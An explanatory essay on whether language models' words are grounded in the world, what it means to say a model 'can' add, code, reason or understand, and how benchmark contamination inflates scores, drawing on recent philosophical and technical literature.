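Coelho Mollo and Millière require the model's internal states to be about things as well, and they set two conditions for this. The state must carry information about the thing through a causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must also have the state because carrying that information was useful. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, which is why pumping is their function. In the same way, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and one of these neurons misrepresents the scene if it fires where there is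 no edge.

Text supplies the causal link, because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it through a chain of other people's words. The usefulness condition is harder to meet, since next-token prediction rewards a model only for matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training with human preferences. When people prefer accurate answers, this training preserves the internal states that help produce them, and the accuracy of an answer about Paris depends on what the city is actually like.

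Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text is sometimes enough for grounding. Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, developed an internal record of which player held each square. When researchers altered the record for one square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network developed this record because tracking the board helped it predict moves. Othello has fixed rules and a small board, however, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training on ordinary text to have the same effect only in limited domains.

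One critic, Grindrod, finds it odd that preference training should make the difference between meaning and its absence, since it is a relatively marginal procedure and not what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs and whether its states mean anything are separate questions. They accept the strange consequence that if a network that had never seen any data had, by sheer coincidence, exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot, it would give the same answers but its states would mean nothing. On their account, no test of a model's answers can establish referential grounding without knowledge of how the model came about.

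Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for referential grounding may also be too easy to meet. In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written after a journal published the article in 2026, they repeat that grounding depends on whether training selected a state for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that the same is true of a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they do not think a system needs a mind for its states to have content. But then referential grounding is much less than most people mean when they ask whether a model knows what it is talking about.

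Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks these accounts describe it in too little detail. The history of a name may connect "Paris" to the French capital, but it does not explain how a model distinguishes that city from Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that people refer using referential profiles. A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction, which together allow an expression or a whole conversation to converge on something. People cannot look inside a speaker's head for a link between a word and a thing, so they judge that the speaker is referring to Paris by the speaker's ability to answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and come back to it later.

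Rhee holds that models lack the memories, perceptions and feelings in human profiles, but that these profiles leave traces in language, which training converts into stable numerical relations. On this view, a model has at most a derivative kind of reference that depends entirely on language. The evidence, which Rhee calls indirect, includes patterns of activity inside models that correspond to particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One advantage of the proposal is that much of a profile shows in behaviour, so an experimenter can test for it by checking, for example, whether a model confuses the two cities. An experimenter can't check a causal history this way.

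### Meaning as a network of relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the view that meaning requires reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen write that nearly everyone accepts. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. Even a word for an ordinary object, such as "postage stamp", is hard to explain by pointing at things. A country could issue stamps of glass, or ones too small to see, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill say that the meaning lies mainly in these relations to payment, letters and delivery. This view, the conceptual role theory of meaning, treats reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

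If meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters and payment has acquired some of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such relations because people used their concepts to write it. They compare learning the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. On this view of meaning, ruling out meaning in a model requires examining its internal states, so describing its training data, as Bender and Koller did, is not enough.

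Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this works for "and" but not for "dog", because relations among words, however many, don't make any word about dogs. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. But they reply that "water" meant something before people could pick out water by its chemical composition, and that discovering it was H₂O enriched a concept people already had.

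The relational view is most plausible for logic and mathematics. A symbol means "and" if it combines with symbols for true and false in the right way, and Piantadosi has shown how a learner could acquire numbers and logic by building up such roles. It is hard to say what the word "two" would need beyond its place among the other numbers and its use in counting. Counting involves things outside the number system, but a text can describe them. A word like "coconut" much more clearly needs something beyond its relations to other words.

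### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that models capture systematic relations but deny that these amount to human meaning. People ground their words by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to one another for what they say. A model learns from the texts they produce. Floridi and colleagues say the model circumvents the grounding problem by exploiting work that humans have already done.

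They make this precise by comparing two ways of getting from a question to statements about the world. Let H be the set of statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and let A be the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The answer is sound if every statement in A is also in H (A ⊆ H). Suppose the question is what plants need for photosynthesis, and H contains light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though incomplete. If it adds soil, it has hallucinated. A refusal to answer is always sound, because A is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. A sound answer can still be false, since reliable texts can be mistaken.

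The definition is hard to apply to new results. A correct new proof appears in no existing text, so whether it counts as sound depends on how much reasoning the ideal person may do. If the person may work out anything that follows from the texts, the model can be sound even when its answer appears in none of them.

According to Floridi and colleagues, people also have direct access to the world through experience, which models lack. A person can learn that Paris is the capital of France, whereas a model learns that people say it is. Floridi and colleagues infer that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model cannot check plausible text against the world.

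Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Floridi and colleagues that a model's connection to the world runs through humans, but the two groups disagree about whether an inherited connection is the model's own. The uranium example favours Coelho Mollo and Millière, since nobody thinks a person's words about uranium are empty because the person learned them from a book. Floridi and colleagues could reply that this person has seen rocks and felt heat, and can understand the book by starting from those, whereas a text-trained model has no such starting point for any word. This is a better argument than saying that the connection is indirect, but it seems to imply that a camera would help, which Floridi and colleagues deny. They count photographs, sensor readings and the results of a model's tools as further representations for it to process. The human eye also turns light into signals, so the difference,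 on their view, must be the experience that accompanies human sight. They admit that it is contentious whether a future system with rich enough sensors and movement could be grounded. Until they say what would ground such a system, their claim about current models depends on a view about experience, and neither better answers from a model nor more sensors would change that view.

### Thought without senses

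Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, disputes the assumption behind many of these doubts, that genuine thought requires senses. The argument is that language models have no senses and therefore do not think. Chalmers asks whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or even form a mental image. Avicenna imagined something similar in the eleventh century, a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers notes that the floating man has senses but isn't using them, so he considers an AI system instead. It starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

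Such a system is conceivable, and Chalmers treats it as possible unless something rules it out. He finds that the usual reasons for ruling it out apply to some thoughts but not all. The concept "red" may consist partly of sensory experience, for example, but "two" probably doesn't. Thinking about water may require a connection to actual water, but that doesn't suggest that adding two and two requires a connection to anything. Someone might still discover that all human thought depends on a hidden process that needs the senses. In that case, Chalmers says, a machine might be "schminking" rather than "thinking", but it could still be on a par with human thinkers.

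He does not claim that language models think, and he describes his case as an overview, not a decisive argument. Its weak point is the inference that something is possible because we can conceive of it. People who imagine a system proving theorems may be imagining only its output, and the two sides disagree about whether that output involves thought. But his examples challenge the view that arithmetic in particular must begin with the senses.

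His account also predicts the limits of a system without senses. A pure thinker could manage logic, mathematics and abstract hypotheses about causes, but it could not think about Barack Obama, because it has no connection to him. A being that receives text about Obama can think about him, much as Luke can think about Peano, but it still could not fully possess the concept "red". It would be like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and can talk knowledgeably about red without having seen it. Its concepts of bodily action, such as walking or dancing, would be incomplete in the same way.

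### What models learn about colour and space, and what images add

If the senses matter for any words, they should matter for those for colours and directions. Michael's octopus learned the relations between colours underwater and needed only a few examples on land to apply the words. Patel and Pavlick ran a similar experiment on GPT-3, as Coelho Mollo and Millière report. They gave it some colour names with the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows, then asked for the numbers for other colour names. GPT-3 did well, but it may have recalled some of the answers, because web pages often list colour names beside these numbers.

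Success on a test of directions is harder to explain by recall. Researchers represented small worlds as grids of characters, with one character marking a position, and showed models which positions matched words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3, unlike the smaller models, could then handle directions and grids it had not been shown, even when the researchers rotated the worlds. In another study, Abdou and colleagues found that the way text-trained models arrange colour terms corresponds to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see.

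These results support Piantadosi and Hill, because text evidently contains much of the structure of colour and space. They also fit Chalmers's view, since he expects a system without senses to learn that structure but not what red looks like. Naming tasks cannot test the second part of his claim.

Adding images to a model's training has made less difference to exam scores than one might expect. Chalmers cites OpenAI's tests of two versions of GPT-4, one trained with images and one without. The two usually had equal or very similar scores on standardised exams, such as those for law school, though the one trained with images sometimes did slightly better. But these exams mostly test verbal skill, so they are weak evidence of whether images improve a model's grasp of sensory words. The evidence on that question is more favourable. Piantadosi and Hill, writing before GPT-4, cite studies in which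 models trained on several kinds of data matched human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

Models trained on both text and images still match people only partly. In a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott, which Floridi and colleagues cite, such models were sensitive to some features of pictures that matter to people, but they differed from people on orientation and on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. Chalmers would expect trouble with affordances, since no one learns what sitting is like from a photograph of a chair. Floridi and colleagues also discuss experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which a matching scene made a word easier to predict, by more than the word's usual neighbors in text could explain. Disabling the parts of the network that carried this information made the predictions worse. So training on images can create links between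 words and pictures that a model uses to predict words. Floridi and colleagues deny that these are links to the world, for the same reason that they reject cameras as a source of grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about images by a different argument. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has a little sensorimotor grounding, but they doubt that it refers to anything, because its training rewards only correct matches. Attaching a language model to a robot does not help if a separate system moves the robot. In their view, images and a body are each neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They see more promise in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movement together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular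 result in the world.

### Which kinds current models have

| Account | What it grants to current models | What it denies or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Referential grounding, mainly through training for accuracy; a little sensorimotor grounding if trained on images | Whether models understand |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words that refer, if the model belongs to a community of speakers | Whether it belongs to one |
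| Rhee | Derivative reference, built from relations in language | Human reference and understanding |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Relational grounding, and with it part of the meaning of words | The parts of meaning that involve appearance and action |
| Floridi and colleagues | The use of text that humans have grounded | Any grounding of the model's own, even with images or tools |
| Chalmers | Reference through language, if models can think at all | Full possession of concepts such as "red" |

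Epistemic grounding is the least controversial kind, because many models now search databases and the web. For agents, though, it is unclear what is grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the underlying model, to the momentary state of the whole system, to a planning module or to a loop of tool use that extends over time. When someone says that an agent with a calculator can add, it is similarly unclear what has that ability.

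These authors disagree most about communicative grounding, which is close to Bender and Koller's idea of meaning because they defined meaning by a speaker's intent. Piantadosi and Hill think it is likely that large models implicitly plan what they write and that their sentences express internal states with at least some meaning. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model cannot make a commitment or take responsibility for a claim, so only the people who use it take part in the conversation.

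## Does saying that a model "can" do something presuppose grounding?

The claim that a model can add could presuppose that its numerals refer to numbers, even if the person making the claim has never wondered whether they do. "John stopped smoking," for example, presupposes that John used to smoke. Linguists have tests for this kind of background assumption.

### What survives a denial

The main test for a presupposition is whether it survives when the sentence is denied or turned into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who sincerely says this accepts that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" or asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still accepts that somebody stole them, so the theft is presupposed. But they don't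 have to accept that the knave broke the law, because that is only an ordinary entailment of the original sentence.

Someone can say "The model can't add" or ask "Can the model add?" without assuming a connection between the model's numerals and numbers. Bender and Koller said that GPT-2 couldn't add, and they gave the missing connection as the reason. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt 1998) describes a conception, named after the philosopher P. F. Strawson, on which a statement with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. For example, "Kepler died in misery" would have no truth value if Kepler had never existed. If "can add" presupposed grounding and GPT-2 lacked it, "GPT-2 can't add" would likewise have no truth value. Bender and Koller's position would then be very odd, because they plainly meant the sentence to be true.

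A handout from the EGG School (2016), a summer school in linguistics, gives a second test for presupposition. When someone says that John stopped smoking, a listener can naturally reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that John used to smoke." It would be strange to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that he had stopped," because that was the news. Someone who hears that the new model can add forty-digit numbers might say, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know there was a new model," but hardly anyone would object that they didn't know its numerals referred to anything.

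The claim that a model can do something might still entail grounding, an entailment that would disappear when the claim is denied. But then it would be contradictory to say that a pocket calculator can add although its symbols mean nothing to it, and few people find that contradictory. A philosopher could argue that the calculator's states do refer to numbers, perhaps on an account as permissive as Coelho Mollo and Millière's. That argument would need a theory of reference, since the meaning of "add" doesn't supply one.

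A third possibility is that grounding is in fact necessary, even though it isn't part of the word's meaning. Running a marathon requires a working heart, but the meaning of "run" doesn't include having one. Bender and Koller made this kind of claim about arithmetic. Evidence can refute such a claim, and the arithmetic of later text-trained models refuted theirs.

Other verbs do carry presuppositions. Anyone who says that Fred knows that the earth moves, or denies that he knows it, accepts that the earth moves, though this presupposition is about the earth and not Fred's symbols. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, give an example closer to the question of grounding. Saying that a system ignored an instruction implies that it could have paid attention, and denying it doesn't remove the implication, since "It didn't ignore the instruction" suggests that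 it did pay attention. Bender and Inie also write that AI does not make "mistakes", with quotation marks because the sentence would otherwise seem to praise the system as infallible. So a critic can't always reject a human-like description just by negating it. But "add" doesn't presuppose attention or aims, as "ignore" and "mistake" do.

### Reliable success when the model "tries"

Even if "can add" does not mean that a model's numerals are grounded, it must mean more than that the model once produced a correct sum. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin work out how much more. They start with Kevin, an expert who supposedly can tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a correct verdict. The simplest test would be to hand him one vase and see whether he gets it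 right. Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements from the flaws in this test.

Kevin might get one vase right by luck, so he has to succeed reliably over a range of vases. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would be silly to say that UNIFORM can do whatever a language model can just because it has some tiny chance of giving any answer the model gives.

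Kevin might also get a vase wrong because the light is bad or he is distracted. He would still have his expertise, so an account of ability must separate competence from performance. For language models, the conditions comparable to lighting include the wording of the prompt, solved examples like those that helped GPT-3 with three-digit sums, and how software splits text into tokens and picks the output tokens. Harding and Sharadin apply their analysis to the bare network and treat everything around it as background conditions, a choice they call largely conventional.

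These two requirements suggest that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers work with this idea, but that it is too weak. They add that the success must not be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised their labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he would score perfectly without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

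In their example for language models, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the correct sum, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. The same goes for a model that is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to choose 57.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis, on which a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably successful when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, and don't mean that the model has a will or makes an effort.

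An explanation of behaviour is good if it predicts what would happen in changed circumstances, so they propose a two-part test. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For addition, the numbers matter and the phrasing doesn't. The table applies the test to their example.

| Instruction before the question | Answer to 23 + 34 | After changing 23 to 24 | After writing "plus" for "+" |
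|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the model adds | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57, by luck | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 |

The second model fails because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. The third fails because its answer varies even when the sum stays the same, though a tester may need several attempts to notice. A model can also try to add and fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the questions are phrased, its answers depend on the numbers, and the best explanation may be that it is adding badly.

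Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by collecting its outputs on many problems under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs where it did not try, and measuring how reliably it succeeds on the rest. They warn against drawing conclusions about an ability if the model tries on only a narrow range of problems. Without that warning, a tester could dismiss every inconvenient failure by saying the model did not try.

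The distinction between trying and succeeding explains why a user with the right prompt can often still get a chatbot to produce hate speech, even after training on human feedback has made it much less likely to do so. Harding and Sharadin say that such training mostly changes how often the model tries, rather than how often it succeeds when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis would face a problem if training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arises for human abilities, and one solution is to require that the agent have some action practically available that would lead to success. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model assigns to the strings that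 would count as that action.

### A non-accidental route is enough

Being able to do something in this sense doesn't require understanding. Suppose that Kevin relies on a rule of thumb about glazes, and that the rule gives the right verdict on every possible vase. Harding and Sharadin think it fair to say that he can use it to detect forgeries. He doesn't need to know when the Ming dynasty ruled or why anyone would forge its vases. He didn't qualify in the earlier example because his method would have given the wrong verdict on some vases.

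They also acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For example, if understanding meaning and merely being sensitive to which words occur together always had the same effects, no change to the input would separate them. The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, any change to the input may matter to the output, leaving the tester nothing irrelevant to change. In such cases, researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what its output is directed at.

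The analysis does not require referential grounding either. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a network that had a chatbot's weights by chance would have meaningless states. Such a network would still give the chatbot's answers to every sum and every variation of it, so on Harding and Sharadin's analysis it can add if the chatbot can. Although the network has those weights by accident, it is not an accident, given the weights, that it answers 57 to one question and 58 to the other.

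The string "57" counts as a correct answer only because people read it as a number, so somebody has to connect the success condition to numbers. A critic could object that the tester has therefore supplied the arithmetic. But it doesn't follow that the model has to make the connection too, just as a kitchen scale can weigh flour without understanding what grams are.

### Add, code, reason and understand

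*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that writers on this subject often argue about a particular mental capacity rather than accepting or rejecting every mental description of language models at once. This is sensible because capability claims with different verbs have different requirements.

A system adds when it is given numerals for two numbers and produces the numeral for their sum. Any method counts, as long as the result is not accidental. Searle argued that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out, since nobody mistakes a computer simulation of the weather for weather. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, reply that the distinction is not always clear, and ask whether people with artificial limbs walk or only simulate walking. They cite a principle from Chalmers, that a simulation of something can be the real thing if being that thing depends only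 on how a system is organised. Addition is an easy case for this principle, because simulating the addition of 23 and 34 produces their actual sum, 57. If adding needs any grounding, it is the relational kind, in which the model's numerals have the right relations to one another.

Knowing when to add is harder than adding. Three apples and five apples make eight apples, but a litre of water and a litre of alcohol make less than two litres of liquid. To get the second case right, a model needs information about liquids. It can get that information from text, so even here, saying that it "can do arithmetic" does not presuppose that it has seen or poured anything. But people who say this often expect the model to handle such cases, and a test of bare sums alone does not support that expectation.

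People usually check whether a model can code by running the program it wrote and comparing what the program does with what it should do. This brings in something outside text, because the computer's behavior doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. But the check happens after the model has finished, and the result would be the same whether the program came from a human, a model or UNIFORM. A program can also pass a test by coincidence. For example, a function that is supposed to double numbers can pass by containing the instruction to return 6 when given 3. Running it on 4 reveals this, just as changing 23 to 24 reveals the model that was told to output 57.

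In its broader sense, "can code" includes finding out what the program is for. Suppose a tomato grower asks for software to control a greenhouse heater. The program may pass all its tests and still kill the plants because the tests use the wrong temperature. Saying that a model can do this job implies that it can find out what the grower wants and what tomatoes need. For that, the model needs reliable information about plants and communicative grounding, in the modest sense of settling with the grower what the words of the request mean. The narrower claim, that the model can write a program to a given specification, requires neither.

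"Reason" is different because it names a process. A person who guesses the right conclusion has not reasoned to it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan generally advises against saying that such systems believe or know things, but he finds reasoning harder to settle because deductive logic is neutral about content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, even if those words mean nothing. So a model's lack of access to the world does not show that it doesn't reason deductively.

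Shanahan doubts the process by which language models produce arguments. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because the computation behind each sentence has the same structure as the inference. He argued that a language model produces text that resembles well-formed arguments and is often valid, but nothing guarantees that it will be. Harding and Sharadin show how a right answer can come from the wrong process. BERT did well on tests that asked whether some premises entail a conclusion, largely because it accepted conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" would entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". When researchers built examples on which such shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

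Shanahan wrote before developers trained models extensively on checked answers. He treated training on human feedback as a small change, after which the model still predicts likely words, but ones its raters would approve of. Training against a proof checker is harder to describe this way, because the reward depends on whether the proof is valid rather than on anyone's approval. This encourages a model to acquire a process that preserves truth, but does not guarantee that it will. Showing that it has requires evidence about the steps as well as the answers.

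Shanahan's point about content applies only to reasoning founded on formal logic, as he acknowledges. Someone who infers from wet streets that it has rained, by contrast, relies on knowing what rain does, and the inference fails if a street-cleaning lorry has just passed. A model needs information about rain and lorries to reason well about the street. Bender and Koller and their critics disagree about whether it needs its own referential connection to them or only the relations that text records. A speaker can say that a model "can reason" without taking a side in that dispute.

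Grounding matters most for the verb "understand", because to understand is always to understand some content. If understanding "red" includes knowing what red looks like, it requires sensorimotor grounding. If it means being able to refer to red things, it requires referential grounding. If it means drawing the right inferences, relations among words may be enough. Nunes and Antunes conclude that nobody can settle whether a program understands without a definition that supplies a test. With such a definition, "the model understands the question" becomes a capability claim like the others. But some people will reject any definition that behaviour alone can satisfy, and Harding and Sharadin's analysis does not help them.

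### The case for restraint

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer not to talk about models as if they were people. Shanahan does not object to saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody who says it means it literally. But he thinks language models are so convincing that users forget such talk is shorthand.

Shanahan compares two answers to the question of which country is south of Rwanda. Bob, a human, tells Alice that it is Burundi. He knows that Alice asked, he wants to inform her, and he could look at a map or argue with her if she disagreed. BOT, a simple chatbot, also answers Burundi, but Shanahan says that it has no idea that anyone asked. The network inside it might be said to know that "Burundi" is a likely next word, but confusing this with knowing where Burundi is would be a category mistake. Similarly, someone can know that "little" comes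 after "Twinkle, twinkle", but the phrase "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

Readers took this to mean that a language model is just a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replies that he was discussing how people should use words, not what models ultimately are. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where someone goes and finds something out. A person asked whether a pot is full can go and look inside, then report back, but a simple chatbot can't. In 2022 he had recommended as much caution about robots with language models as about chatbots. In 2024 he says the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain vision, then tools such as web search and running code, then a body.

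By Shanahan's own standard, then, some restraint has become less necessary. A programming agent that suspects a fault in one file, runs a test, reads the result and looks in another file does something like what he wants done with the pot. We can say that this agent "thinks the fault is in the other file" with fewer caveats than a similar claim about BOT would need.

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) objects to one of Shanahan's conditions, that a believer must be able to revise beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Many people are dogmatic and revise badly, yet they still have beliefs, and ChatGPT does revise. Cappelen and Dever told it about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it put the chance of drawing a red marble at 99.9%. When they added that the marble they had drawn was small, it lowered the chance to zero. ChatGPT responded appropriately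 to the new information, but the user had done the looking and reported the result. Shanahan's condition was about finding things out, so the programming agent is a better counterexample than the marbles. The point about dogmatic people is also weaker than it seems, since a dogmatic person can look into the pot but may not bother.

Bender and Inie want much more restraint than Shanahan does. They would avoid saying that a system answers a question or tells a user something, because these words entail an ability and a wish to communicate. They also object to the word "capabilities". They want people to describe what they use a system to do, and to say what it is "good for" rather than what it is "good at". They are concerned partly about trust, and cite research in which people associated the name "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than names like "decision support systems".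 They are also concerned about responsibility, because a sentence with the system as its subject leaves out the people who built it and chose to use it.

Researchers may mislead themselves in the same way. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that the same assumptions can narrow research. For example, researchers may assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language, or that a benchmark made for humans is the right way to test a model.

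Bender and Inie's rewording captures a real distinction. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what people can do with it, and note that an inexperienced programmer might be able to create malicious software with a model that could not create it alone. But the rewording cannot replace capability claims altogether. "This model is good for adding up invoices" is useful advice only if the model will also add up next month's invoices correctly, which is a prediction about the model. A description of current uses also leaves out any ability that nobody has used yet. Governments want to know in advance whether a model could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. Someone who follows Bender and Inie could ask what people would be able to do with the model, but answering would require much the same tests.

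### The case for taking the words literally

Cappelen and Dever think that people who say ChatGPT answered their question mean it, and are right. They start from what users observe, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France and answering that it is Paris. They then argue that whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things also believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind with beliefs, goals and the ability to reason. They say that their argument does not depend on any particular theory of the mind, and they leave consciousness aside.

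Cappelen and Dever use several linguistic tests to answer the objection that talk of language models answering questions is loose, like saying that dinner will be ready in an hour. Someone who says that the refrigerator is angry will back down when asked whether refrigerators can really get angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT explained how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by the claim and probably describe the route. Loose claims can also be qualified with words like "roughly", as in "roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that its answer was somewhat off the point, not that it did something resembling answering. And people say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", which would be strange if the verb were literal for Simon and loose for Claude.

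They also argue that loose talk needs a precise version for people to fall back on, and that nobody has one for Claude. This is less convincing, because Shanahan offers one, namely that the weights dispose the system to emit one string when prompted with another. He says people avoid it because it is cumbersome, which is a common reason for speaking loosely.

Cappelen and Dever reject the suggestion that users only pretend that chatbots answer them, as children pretend that a leaf is a teacup. They argue that pretending takes effort and people eventually stop, whereas users treat chatbots as answering for as long as they use them. Pretending also allows choice, since children whose stick breaks can decide whether the sword it stood for has broken too. But if Claude outputs that Madrid is the capital of Spain, users cannot decide that it has asked about their favourite film.

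These tests are good evidence of what speakers mean, but much weaker evidence that the speakers are right. In 1904, a spectator who said that Clever Hans had worked out 14 plus 12 would not have backed down when challenged, and would have added that the schoolmaster had worked it out too. Pfungst changed the conditions and showed that the spectator was wrong. Cappelen and Dever accept that later evidence can overturn observations, but that makes tests like Harding and Sharadin's decisive, at least for verbs with a clear success condition. Shanahan could add that he predicted that speakers would not back down, since he worried that users would forget they were using shorthand.

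In their reply to Bender and Koller, Cappelen and Dever agree that using language may require a connection to the world. But they are surer that ChatGPT can say that Paris is in France than they are of any theory of reference, so they conclude that ChatGPT meets the requirement, whatever it turns out to be. People knew that humans could talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of how names refer. Cappelen and Dever would also give no weight to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, because they think a few theorists' reactions to an odd story cannot outweigh billions of real conversations.

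Bender and Inie agree with Cappelen and Dever that telling someone something, taken literally, requires an intention to communicate. Bender and Inie are sure that ChatGPT has no such intention, so they conclude that it tells nobody anything, whereas Cappelen and Dever infer the intention because they are sure that it does tell people things. More conversations with ChatGPT won't settle this, because each side already has an explanation for how the conversations look. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts part of each position, holding that people's judgments about chatbots and traditional philosophical views both reflect assumptions drawn from the human case.

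The claim that a model can add does not depend on whether Cappelen and Dever are right about ChatGPT's mind. A calculator reliably gives correct answers to many different sums. If that were enough for knowledge, then by their conditionals the calculator would know arithmetic, believe it and have goals. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this by saying that the calculator never understood a question, so their conditionals do not apply to it. But then adding correctly is not enough to make the conditionals apply, and someone who rejects all their conclusions about ChatGPT's mind can still say literally that ChatGPT adds.

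## How can one tell whether a model has already seen the answer?

Harding and Sharadin's Kevin could identify every forgery in a test if he had seen the vases before and memorised their labels. A language model may be in the same position, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and developers train on much of it. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data.

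Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them, no easier than the rest, were in a model's training data. The model correctly answers 95% of those 300 and 60% of the other 700. It gets 285 + 420 = 705 right, so its score is 70.5%, although it would score only 60% on new questions. Someone who sees only the score cannot distinguish this model from one that scored 70.5% without having seen any of the questions.

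The inflation is the share of items the model has seen multiplied by the gain in accuracy from having seen them, here 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105, or 10.5 points. If the model could have answered 95% of the 300 questions correctly without having seen them, the inflation would be zero. So a tester needs to know both whether the model has seen the items and whether that changed its answers.

### Copies, equivalents and practice

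The simplest kind of contamination is a verbatim copy of a test item in the training data. Outsiders can look for such copies in the case of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

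A model can also learn how to solve a test item from a training item that is worded differently. One problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, is to find the average number of pages in Jack's six books, which make a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. A model might instead have trained on a problem about Maria, who owns six volumes with a combined thickness of 12 inches and 80 pages to each inch. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an item a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

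Developers can also train a model heavily on the type of task in a test without using any of the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, developers may rewrite training text as questions and answers, or choose training data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores.

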